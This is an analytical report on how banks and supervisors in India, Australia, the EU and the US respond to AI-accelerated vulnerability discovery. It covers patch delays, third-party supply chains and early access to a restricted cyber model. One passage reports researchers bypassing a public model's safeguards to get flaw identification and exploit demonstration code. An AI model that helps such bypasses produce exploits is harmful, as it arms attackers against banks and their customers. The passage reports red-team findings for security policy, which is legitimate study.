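The RBI gave Indian banks until the end of June to complete a gap assessment and have their boards approve it. In the assessment, a bank checks its practices against each of the supervisor's demands and records what is missing. Board approval matters because fixing many of the causes of slow repair requires money or a decision by the bank's leaders, such as hiring programmers or accepting a night without online banking. It also makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know about the gaps.

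In the same month, the Reserve Bank of India published a survey of 33 banks and 10 large non-bank lenders in its financial stability report. About 40 of the 43 respondents (93%) reported low or no exposure in critical services to legacy systems, meaning those that are out of support, await a major upgrade or can't receive patches.

The lenders were assessing themselves and reporting to the authority that can fine them, and they can differ on what "low" means. They can also report only the systems they know about. In the same survey, 98% rated their current cyber risk as very low to moderate, but lenders ranked AI-enabled attacks as the top risk for the next 12 months. Most placed their own preparation for such attacks at the "Developing" or "Intermediate" stage rather than "Mature". A lender can feel safe today and still expect trouble next year, but these answers suggest that lenders' confidence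 will last only if attackers don't become more capable.

The Reserve Bank of India counts testing and the reporting of serious incidents to boards and regulators as strengths of these lenders. It wants staff training and better forensic preparation, which means keeping records that show how an intruder got in. Those records also help with repair, because a bank needs to know which flaw the intruder used to decide which one to close first.

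About two-thirds of the survey's respondents had added IT and security staff in the year to March 2026, and 71% had increased security's share of IT spending over three years. Yet 81% spent less than 5% of revenue on IT in 2025–26. The RBI warns that this percentage depends on how each lender organises its technology, so a low figure doesn't prove neglect.

The survey also leaves out the smallest institutions. India had 1,826 co-operative banks at the end of March, according to another chapter of the Reserve Bank of India's June report, and none took part. The same chapter describes a cybersecurity strategy that a group of ministries is drafting for the whole financial sector. The RBI hopes it will lead to common standards across regulators.

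A second Australian regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which oversees financial markets and how firms treat their customers, sent firms a public letter in May calling for urgent improvements in cyber security. In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, ranging from large banks to mortgage brokers. Their *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) summarises the discussions.

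Participants said that Anthropic's post about Mythos had been a "crystallising moment" for many boards. They counted timely patching among the basics that matter more than any new AI tool. They were also concerned that legacy systems can slow both repair before an attack and recovery after it. Many of their suggestions were about decisions that a bank with only hours to act needs to have made already, such as who may shut down a service and which systems to restore first.

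APRA and ASIC suggest that boards ask whether their firm can find, rank and fix critical flaws "quickly enough", and that they seek proof that repairs happen within acceptable timeframes. The regulators don't say what timeframe they would accept, so a bank that takes 30 days and one that takes three could both answer yes. The roundtables were conversations rather than inspections, and they produced no figures on patching. Participants thought the industry still had to move from awareness to action.

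The ECB applied the most formal pressure. On 26 May it met euro-area banks to discuss the new models. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its Supervisory Board, said a letter to the heads of the largest banks would follow, according to Ara's *The ECB demands of European banks a plan to protect themselves* (2026). That same week, Pape's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026) noted that American regulators had set no formal expectations of this kind. On 7 July the ECB sent the letter to the 110 banks it supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

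Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, told each bank to send in an action plan by 31 October 2026. On patching, Buch asks banks to:

- identify all their hardware and software, including open-source parts and software from outside firms;
- protect and patch systems that face the internet first, then cloud and internal systems, starting with the critical ones;
- scan for flaws in order of priority, with AI tools where these are suitable and people oversee them;
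- prepare for more patches, arriving more often, and have enough staff to install them;
- adapt their approval rules so that urgent fixes go through quickly without making operations unstable;
- check whether budgets, tools and staff are sufficient for faster patching;
- update the limits and measures they use for IT risk, including those for how often they patch.

The list covers most of the steps where the bank in the example lost its 30 days. The plan was due on a fixed date, but Buch offers the individual actions only "for consideration" and sets no maximum number of days for any repair. She is firmer about relevant weaknesses that the ECB has already found, for instance in on-site inspections or its 2024 cyber stress test, and says banks should deal with these without delay.

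The ECB also gave banks some relief by moving its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and saying it might adjust inspections and less urgent repairs case by case. This makes sense, because the people who fill in questionnaires are often the people who manage patches. However, the ECB will get its next regular data on banks' IT risks five months late.

### Whether banks now repair faster

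The action plans might have shown how fast banks repair flaws, but the ECB has not published any results. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks' Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that Buch said on 7 December that the ECB was still assessing the plans and would share its findings with the banks. Because the plans describe what banks intend to do, patching times will be needed to check whether they did it.

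A separate ECB review suggests that banks have much to repair. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest yearly review found weaknesses in cyber security and IT at 92% of the banks it supervises and gave nearly three-quarters of those it supervises poor scores. Such weaknesses can concern anything from access rights to backups, so the 92% is not the share of banks that patch slowly. In the Indian survey, nearly every lender was comfortable with its own level of risk. The results most likely differ because the ECB graded the European banks, while the Indian lenders judged themselves.

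Indirect evidence suggests that some banks have sped up. Moynihan spoke of patching in real time, and HSBC has moved staff to cyber defence. The Straits Times, citing an unnamed source at another large bank, reported that the bank was rushing to install a wave of patches in November. But a bank that installs three times as many patches as last year can still take 30 days to install each one, and if the number of flaws has more than tripled, its backlog will have grown.

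Pressure from supervisors has led to plans, assessments and probably more patching, but no published measurement yet shows that banks repair a given flaw sooner than they did before April 2026. The last broad figure, Verizon's median repair time, had risen, but it predates Mythos.

To measure a change in patching speed, a supervisor would need to know when the same group of banks received and finished installing comparable patches, before and after April. It would also have to look at the slowest installations as well as the median. If a bank patches 36 of its 40 machines in five days and the four oldest in 90, its median is five days, but an attacker who finds one of those four has up to 90 days to exploit it.

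## Third-party IT providers and software that many banks share

The bank in the website example couldn't start its repair until 20 March, when the maker of the server program published a patch. The maker had known about the flaw since 1 March, but the bank had nothing to install for those 19 days. Banks buy or rent much of their software, so part of a repair often happens at a firm whose staff and priorities the bank doesn't control.

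### Who can repair what

| Software | Who writes the fix | Who installs it | What the bank can do while it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the bank | The bank's programmers | The bank | Everything, since it controls the whole repair |
| Bought, and run on the bank's machines | The maker | The bank | Block access to the weak part |
| A service that a provider runs | The provider | The provider | Restrict the connection or stop using the service |
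| An open-source component inside any of these | The project's maintainers, often volunteers | Whoever built the component into the program | Replace it, but only in programs the bank wrote |

Software suppliers usually keep their source code private, so a bank's programmers can't fix a flaw in a purchased program even if they understand it. Open-source code is public, and a bank may correct it in its own programs. But when a supplier has built an open-source component into a product, a bank that updates the component itself risks breaking the product and losing the supplier's support.

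Outside providers can also speed up repairs. A provider that runs one copy of a payment service for 200 banks only has to patch it once. If every bank ran its own copy, each would have to find, test and install the patch, and the slowest might take months.

### A repair that passes through three firms

Suppose a bank lets customers upload payslips when they apply for a loan. The bank bought its loan application software from a software maker. The software includes a document-scanning module from another firm, and that module uses an open-source library to read PDF files. On 1 June the library's maintainers disclose a serious flaw and release a corrected version.

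| Who acts | What they do | Finished | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module firm | Builds in the corrected library, tests and releases | 13 June | 12 |
| Maker of the loan program | Builds in the new module, tests and releases | 3 July | 20 |
| Bank | Tests and installs the new loan program | 2 August | 30 |

The repair takes 62 days in total because each of the three firms has to wait for the one before. If an attacker has a working exploit on 6 June, the bank is exposed for 57 days. A bank that cut its own part from 30 days to five would still be exposed for 32 days, and one that installed the update within minutes would be exposed for 27. The suppliers could shorten the repair time by working in parallel, for example if the maintainers warned them privately before publishing the flaw.

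The bank may not know about any of this until July, because the CVE names the PDF library and the bank's inventory lists only the loan program. The module firm may also have merged the library into a larger file under another name, in which case a scan for the library would find nothing. If a provider runs the loan program as a service, the bank has no files to scan. The component lists that the RBI wants banks to keep would help only if they include each component's own components and suppliers update them with each release.

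An attacker doesn't need the list. He can upload a malicious PDF to every bank's loan page and see where it works.

The bank's records can also leave out the delay. If the bank first hears of the flaw on 3 July, it records a remediation time of 30 days, although the flaw had been public for 62 days by the time it finished. A supervisor who collected only banks' own patching times would miss the first 32 days, more than half of the total.

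### One flaw, many banks

Shared software makes banks more likely to have outages at the same time. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that five or more banks have one in the same month is about 1 in 26,000. If all 20 depend on one provider and fail only when it fails, the chance that they all go down together is 1 in 50. Each bank's own risk is still 2%, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference.

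*Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) measures how much large American banks rely on the same providers. It uses data on the 100 largest banks and the 100 largest other financial firms from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, and identifies about 200 providers whose failure could cause losses at many of these firms at once. Several services, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, were each connected to at least 95 of the 100 banks.

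CyberCube counts a firm as high-risk if it scores badly on security and is also heavily exposed to attacks. About 55% of the shared providers were high-risk, compared with 27% of the banks. The gap doesn't show that providers are more careless than banks, because the exposure score depends partly on a firm's size, and a huge cloud company could be rated high-risk with only middling security. The security score also relies mostly on what outsiders can observe, such as unpatched software, and leaves out much of what a firm does internally to limit damage.

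Chang and colleagues also simulated attacks, and destructive malware at a cloud provider affected up to 90 of the 100 banks. The median loss for all the banks together was $0.2 billion, but the loss at the 99.9th percentile was $43.5 billion, about 13 times the figure for routine incidents in a similarly bad year. Chang and colleagues give a ratio of up to about 60, but they add the extreme losses from six scenarios that are unlikely to all happen together. The simulations also leave out losses that spread from one financial firm to another, so the loss estimates could instead be too low.

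In May and June 2023, criminals exploited a zero-day flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer program, and stole data from its users. Rodríguez Fernández (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 66 million people, and that many financial firms were among the victims.

In a September 2026 speech, *Emerging Technologies in Finance*, RBI deputy governor Jain (2026) warned that financial firms may come to depend on a few cloud companies, technology vendors and AI model providers. A failure at one of these could disrupt many institutions at once. Jain named no provider and gave no figures for India, so the speech shows that the RBI is concerned but not how heavily Indian banks rely on the same suppliers.

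Jain's inclusion of AI model providers also matters for defence, because if most banks search their code with the same model, they may all miss the same flaws. According to Rodríguez Fernández, the three largest providers supplied 44% of the outside AI models that British financial firms used in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

### When an attack becomes a financial crisis

Banco de España is more specific than the other supervisors about how an attack could turn into a crisis. It starts from evidence that a cyberattack can lead customers to move their money to a bank they think is safer, whether or not it is. This would become a crisis only if simultaneous, severe and prolonged attacks on many banks, or on a provider that many banks use, made people lose confidence in enough institutions to leave the whole system short of cash.

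If any one of these conditions is missing, banks can cope more easily. If attackers hit one bank at a time, its customers can move their deposits to a healthy bank, and the money stays in the banking system. If the attack is mild, such as one that slows a mobile app, few customers will leave. If it is short, a bank can get through it on its reserves or a few days' borrowing. Banco de España therefore considers isolated incidents unlikely to matter much for financial stability.

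The largest recent cases fit this reasoning. The faulty CrowdStrike update and the MOVEit attack each hit many firms at once, but most banks soon recovered from the update, and the MOVEit attackers stole data without stopping payments. In November 2023 ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, struck the American arm of the Chinese bank ICBC. Chang and colleagues write that the attack briefly affected the whole market for US government debt, so trouble at one bank can spread. The attack did not lead to a run on other banks.

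An attacker can stop many banks at once much more easily if they share a provider. Stopping 50 banks separately would take 50 successful break-ins, each against different defences, whereas one break-in at a provider they all use may be enough. AI could also help with separate break-ins, although the victims of the August attack on the print-management program all ran the same flawed software. Keeping 50 banks out of service for weeks is harder, because their staff and the provider's will be working to restore them.

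Banco de España also describes how damage could build slowly, without a dramatic event. If serious attacks kept recurring, banks would have to spend more on security, and some would pay more to borrow. Companies that suffered attacks might fail to repay their loans. Lower profits would then leave banks less able to absorb other shocks, such as a recession.

### Incidents in Italy and the rest of the EU

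Banca d'Italia counted 80% more IT incidents in 2023–25 than in the previous three years, and twice as many cyber incidents. It recorded no significant losses. The count covers payment and electronic-money institutions as well as banks.

Attacks explain only part of this rise, since the total grew almost as fast as the number of cyber incidents. If cyber incidents were 18% of the total in the earlier period, for example, they would have been 20% in the later one. DORA's reporting rules also took effect in the last of these years and may have led firms to report more. The figures end before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Panetta did not say how many incidents began at a provider. He warned that long supply chains concentrated in a few providers can turn a local disruption into a wide one.

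The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets published their first yearly count of major IT incidents under DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, in June 2026. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* gives a total of 3,383 for 2025, about a third of which affected more than one country. Almost a third originated in failures at third parties, and two thirds caused clients little or no disruption, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). Only 10% related to cybersecurity, according to the law firm Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT related incidents under DORA*.

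Even if every one of those cybersecurity incidents had started at a third party, about two thirds of the third-party failures would have had another cause, such as a technical fault. So in 2025 banks had more reason to worry about a provider's ordinary breakdowns than about attacks on it. This could change if AI makes attacks easier. The first year's data are also rough. The *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary by Spain's securities regulator, CNMV, mentions that firms report incidents differently across countries.

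### What happened when attackers hit a provider

The best evidence on how an attack on a provider spreads comes from a real attack in the United States. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) uses confidential Federal Reserve data to trace the attack's effects on payments. Kotidis and Schreft withhold the provider's name and the dates, and say only that the attack lasted several days. The detailed figures come from their 2023 working version and may differ from those in the published article.

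When the provider discovered the attack, it took its systems offline to limit the damage. More than 50 banks and other institutions relied on it to send payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transferring money between banks. Fedwire itself kept working, and the affected banks could still reach it through a website or by phone, but a caller could usually send only three payments per call.

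To isolate the effect of the attack, Kotidis and Schreft compared the provider's customers with banks that didn't use it. For each pair of sending and receiving banks, they measured how payments had changed from the same weekday a week earlier. They also compared payments to the same receiving bank on the same day, so that a busy or quiet day wouldn't distort the result.

| Period | Fall in number of payments | Fall in value of payments |
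|---|---|---|
| First day | 33% | 46% |
| Middle days | 13% | 20% |
| Last day | 11% | 18% |

Even on the first day, the attack held up only 0.32% of the value of all Fedwire payments. The affected banks normally sent 0.7% of that value, and they sent more than half of their usual amount by other means. They gave priority to larger payments in the afternoon and evening, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open late to give them more time.

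The shortage of money then spread to banks that had never used the provider, because banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Small banks, especially those with low reserves, became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Some larger banks borrowed from other lenders, and the largest drew on their reserves. These banks fell behind on payments during the first day but largely caught up that evening, so they passed on little of the shortage.

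For most of the attack, the banks could only work around the outage and wait for the provider to restore service. On the last day, banks that were still waiting sent payments worth 46% less than normal, as large a drop as on the first day. Reconnecting the other banks had cut that day's total disruption by 62%.

Banks couldn't have avoided this by keeping a second provider in reserve. Each provider sells an expensive bundle of services that doesn't work with competitors' systems, and switching providers takes a long time.

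The case supports Banco de España's view that an attack on a common provider can strain many banks without causing a crisis. But the outcome depended on which banks used the provider. Ten banks send about 60% of Fedwire payments, and the biggest banks usually connect to Fedwire directly. If all ten had depended on the provider and their payments had fallen by the same 46%, more than a quarter of all Fedwire payments would have stopped. Borrowing from other banks might then have been much harder, because the likely lenders would have been in trouble too.

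### Why nobody pays to search shared code

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms may spend too little on finding and disclosing flaws in software that others also use, because the firm that searches pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit.

Suppose 50 banks use the PDF library from the loan example. A thorough search would cost €100,000, and finding the flaw would save each bank an expected €10,000. The search is worth €500,000 to the banks together, but no single bank will pay €100,000 to save €10,000, so each waits for another to do it. If all 50 shared the cost, each would pay €2,000 and gain €8,000 on average.

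A commercial supplier has more reason to search its software for flaws than any one bank does, because a bad flaw could anger all its customers at once. Kotidis and Schreft give two reasons why this may not be enough. Banks often can't observe how secure a provider is, so they can't easily reward good security. Switching is also so expensive that customers tend to stay with a careless provider. The volunteers who maintain a free software library have no customers to lose and usually no budget for a search.

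Aldasoro and colleagues see a case for coordinated scanning and for sharing the results. They also want authorities to involve critical suppliers, such as cloud companies, and to run exercises in which attackers break in through third-party software faster than they used to. They don't estimate how large the underinvestment is, and AI may be reducing it. If the cost of a search falls from €100,000 to €8,000, a bank in the example would pay for it alone.

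For joint scanning to work, the banks would first have to pool their lists of software components to find out which ones they share. They would then need to report flaws privately to the maintainers and tell all members as soon as a fix was ready. Until then, the group would hold a list of unrepaired flaws in many banks' systems, which attackers would want to steal. Telling more members before then would give them more time to block access to the flawed component, but would also make a leak more likely.

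If a group of banks paid to find flaws but left volunteers to fix them, it would mostly create a backlog like the one that led cURL to close its flaw-reporting programme. The banks would do better to send a tested fix with each report.

### DORA and the rules in Australia and India

DORA gives EU banks and their supervisors several ways to influence suppliers. A bank must keep a register of its contracts with IT providers. For services that support critical functions, the contract must let the bank and its supervisor inspect the provider, require the provider to help when an incident occurs, and allow the bank to leave. Under the detailed rules, banks must also track the open-source libraries in these services and check that providers report critical flaws to them, so a bank that did this well would have known about the PDF library in June.

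DORA also requires the most important banks to undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally every three years. Providers whose systems support the functions being tested have to take part. Without this rule, testers might have to stop at the boundary between the bank's network and a cloud company's, which a real attacker would cross.

DORA also brings the most important providers under direct European oversight. The authorities designated 19 critical providers in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. The 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. They can penalize a provider that refuses to cooperate with an inspection, but a provider may decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort,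 national supervisors can tell banks to stop using a provider.

European authorities can now inspect the big cloud companies, so Rodríguez Fernández's statement that cloud companies and AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI fall outside any banking regulator's direct supervision is too strong. It holds better for the AI developers, which were not among the 19. Supervision of providers is also spreading beyond the EU. Bloomberg's *RBI sees common technology providers as financial stability risk* (2026) reports that Britain, too, moved this year to strengthen its oversight of critical third parties.

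Supervisors in Australia and India oversee IT providers mainly through the banks. APRA's standard on operational risk, in force since July 2025, requires a bank to keep a register of its material service providers and to make sure APRA has the right to visit them. The RBI's 2023 directions on IT outsourcing leave final responsibility with the bank's board and require contracts that give the RBI access to the provider's records. In both countries, the supervisor's power over a provider therefore depends on the contract the bank negotiated.

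### Responsible for what only the supplier can patch

Under all these rules, a bank remains responsible for its suppliers' failures. Panetta took the same view in May and added that the suppliers have similar responsibilities. Jain also said that institutions remain responsible for the consequences of computation they outsource.

Holding the bank responsible gives it more reason to choose a careful supplier and saves customers from having to pursue a software company they have never heard of. But in the loan example, the bank was responsible for all 62 days of the repair and could shorten only the last 30.

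A contract can narrow the gap by setting a deadline, such as three days for critical patches. A large bank may get such a clause, but a small one usually has to accept a cloud company's standard terms. If the supplier misses the deadline, the bank can claim compensation months later, but an attacker may have an exploit within hours. The open-source maintainers at the start of the chain have no contract with the bank and no obligation to it.

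DORA's direct oversight doesn't close the gap either. It covers the largest providers, but the vulnerable module may come from a firm with 30 employees that no supervisor has heard of. An inspection can improve how a provider handles patches in general, but it won't produce a missing patch within a week.

When a supplier is late with a fix, the bank can only disconnect the service, which causes the outage it was trying to prevent. The choice is easier for a bank that has another way to do the work. In the loan example, staff could take payslips at the counter for a few weeks. Payments need earlier preparation. The manual routes into Fedwire required authorisation and identity checks that banks had to arrange in advance, and the banks affected by the attack were slow to switch. On the first day, 26% of them sent no payments, compared with 7% on a normal day.

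## Whether banks should get such models before the public

A bank that finds a flaw in its own code before attackers do can repair it quietly and at its usual pace. In April 2026 Mythos was one of the best tools for finding such flaws, but a bank could use it only with Anthropic's permission. For months afterwards, banks, central banks and governments argued over who should get that permission, and how long before the public.

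### Who had access, and when

JPMorganChase had access to Mythos from the first day. By 24 April, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup reportedly had it too, though Anthropic had publicly confirmed only JPMorganChase (Starling Insights, *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI*, 2026). BNY, a New York bank that holds securities for other financial firms, was testing restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-April (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic also invited Fifth Third, a regional bank, to join Project Glasswing (Tearsheet, *What Fifth Third’s invitation to Project Glasswing says about the bank’s role*).

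All of these banks are American. In the same month, a senior executive at a big bank in Europe said his firm was still talking to Anthropic "to get a look at this model", according to The Irish Times.

British banks expected to get the model next. On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said they would have it within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). They were still waiting in late May. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. In July Reuters reported that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the British arms of American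 lenders. The head of one of the country's largest banks said big British lenders still had no date for access.

On 1 June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* reported, citing unnamed people, that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access to Mythos. ENISA advises governments and companies but does not supervise banks.

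The next day Anthropic announced the expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic did not name the new organisations. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists Australia, India, Italy and Spain among the countries, so the expansion included at least one organisation in each of the four supervisors' countries.

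That organisation may not have been a bank. The expansion was meant to bring in industries such as power, water and healthcare, and many of the new partners were software suppliers. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. Three days after the announcement, the RBI's governor said that, as far as he knew, no Indian bank had the model.

Some supervisors also lacked access to Mythos. The Federal Reserve had warned about the model and helped to call the urgent meeting of American bank chiefs in April, but it had no access for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). During that time, some of the banks the Fed supervises were using Mythos to find flaws.

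### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that block risky cyber requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied worldwide and even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access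 to Fable 5* (2026). The company's other models kept working, presumably including the original Mythos.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result.

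On 26 June the government exempted some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and they got Mythos 5 back. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the controls ended.

The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order. The episode showed that a bank in Milan or Mumbai could lose access within an evening, without explanation, under a rule no court had examined.

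### What the authorities wanted

In May, Banco de España asked for firms outside the United States to be admitted to Project Glasswing or something like it. The economists at the Bank for International Settlements argued more generally for giving defenders access first. Neither said how many banks should get access, or which ones.

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the UPI instant payment system, sought early access to Mythos, while Indian authorities reportedly told banks not to use it. These positions can be compatible. A flaw in UPI would affect nearly every bank in the country, so a search for flaws by one central body would do a lot of good, and dozens of banks would not each have to send sensitive code abroad. In June the Reserve Bank of India was still hoping for access and waiting for details.

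Frank Elderson of the ECB said that lack of access to Mythos was no excuse for waiting. Banks can do most of what the ECB asked of them in July without it, including completing an inventory, hiring people to install patches and shortening their approval processes. They can also search for flaws with other models. In its progress report of 22 May, Anthropic said that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

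Banca d'Italia prepared for the public release of the new models. The release came sooner than many expected, but it offered less capability than the plan assumed. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older, weaker model answers it instead. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, works in much the same way, and security teams that need more have to apply for Mythos 5.2 or another model with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. An Italian bank that waited for the public version therefore got a model that was better at programming but lacked the full ability to find and exploit flaws that Panetta had spoken about.

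Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone was trying to get access to Mythos but that it was right to limit access for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. APRA took no public position on access.

### How much a head start is worth

The main argument for early access is that a bank can find and repair flaws before attackers can look for them. This works only if the bank finishes the repairs before attackers have a similar model.

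Suppose a bank gets the model 60 days before attackers do, and finds a flaw in its own code on the first day. If the repair takes 20 days, the flaw is gone 40 days before the attackers start looking. If the repair takes 120 days, they have 60 days in which to use it. A flaw is safe from them when:

day of discovery + repair time ≤ length of the lead

This is true of every flaw the bank finds in the first 40 days if repairs take 20 days, but it is never true if they take 120 days.

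Even in the slow case, the bank is better off than if it had started on the same day as the attackers. The table is based on the assumptions that attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they have the model, and that a bank without early access finds the flaw that same day.

| Repair time | Exposure without a head start | Exposure with a 60-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 20 days | 0 days |
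| 120 days | 120 days | 60 days |

The head start removes 60 days of exposure for the slow repair and 20 for the fast one. Which gain is worth more depends on how likely an attack is each day. If the flaw is in a public website and the chance of an attack is 2% a day, the head start cuts the chance of an attack before the repair from 33% to zero for the fast repair, and from 91% to 70% for the slow one. If the flaw is in an obscure internal program and the chance is 0.1% a day, the fast repair goes from 2% to zero and the slow one from 11% to 6%. The strict test is therefore about right for flaws that attackers will find quickly, but for other flaws a head start is useful even when the repair comes late.

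### How long the lead was

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, but OpenAI put strict limits on the public versions, so most attackers couldn't use its full abilities. Banks with early access keep their lead over attackers until attackers get a similar model without such limits, most likely an open-weight one.

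On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. The British testers' figures suggested that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would arrive sooner, between early August and early November, but the testers warned against relying on such projections.

If attackers caught up on 7 August, a bank with access from 7 April had a lead of 122 days, just enough for a 120-day repair that began at once. A bank that joined on 2 June had 66 days. A British bank still waiting in mid-July could have had little more than three weeks. If attackers caught up on 7 November instead, the first two banks had 214 and 158 days. Some launch partners had a longer lead because they had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement.

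The date of access therefore mattered a great deal, and the delays outside the United States may have removed much of the benefit. This is the best argument for the Spanish request. Fairness alone is a weaker argument, because a government could treat all countries equally by keeping the model from everyone.

Software that many banks use is different, because attackers can start studying the flaws once the maker publishes a patch, however early the banks got the model. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. People who updated promptly were safer, but anyone who took a month to update spent that time using a browser with hundreds of flaws that attackers could study.

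A bank can fix its own code without telling anyone, and nobody else is likely to search that code on its behalf. Early access therefore helps most with internet-connected programs that the bank wrote itself and can repair within weeks. It helps much less with an old core banking system, unless the bank can quickly block access to the flaws it finds.

### What early users found and fixed

There are few results from banks. Anthropic's report of 22 May gives only one example, a case of fraud. An attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, and Mythos helped the bank detect and stop a $1.5 million transfer. The example shows that the model has uses in a bank besides finding flaws, but not how many flaws any bank found or how quickly it repaired them.

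In the programme's first weeks, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published what happened to the findings, which gives the best picture of how flaws go from discovery to repair. The table covers flaws rated high or critical.

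| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos reported the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Someone checked the report | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
| The project's maintainers had heard of it | About 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. The results show what share of the reports were correct, which the April evidence did not. About 91% of the checked reports described a real flaw, but Mythos was less reliable on severity. If a bank received 100 reports marked as serious and the same rates applied, about 62 would describe serious flaws, 28 would describe real but minor ones, and nine or ten would be wrong. Its staff could handle that many errors, although the rates come from open-source code and might be worse for a bank's own programs.

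The last two rows of the table show that maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic says the figure is low partly because many reports were just a few weeks old and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also describes a shortage of people, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic adds that a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would tend to be the easy ones, so it should rise as they patch the rest. If a given flaw does take two weeks and the bank then needs its usual 30 days, the whole repair takes 44 days. That fits within a 60-day lead only if Mythos finds the flaw in the first 16 days and the software's maintainers hear of it at once.

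Companies repaired their own code faster. Customers used Opus 4.7 to make 2,100 patches in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to these companies not having to go through volunteers. That is encouraging for banks, which also control their own code. But Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the same customers found and left open, which limits what the number shows.

### The case against admitting more banks

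Every new organisation adds people who could misuse the model or lose their log-in details. If each gives access to 20 employees, 50 organisations create 1,000 accounts and 200 create 4,000, and a criminal needs only one. British officials have already seen attackers using illegally resold access to other models. Supporters of access can reply that Anthropic can monitor an account and close it, which nobody can do with a copy of an open-weight model. A stolen account might give a criminal only a few days with Mythos. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools, and it could hardly vet and monitor that many as closely as the first 50.

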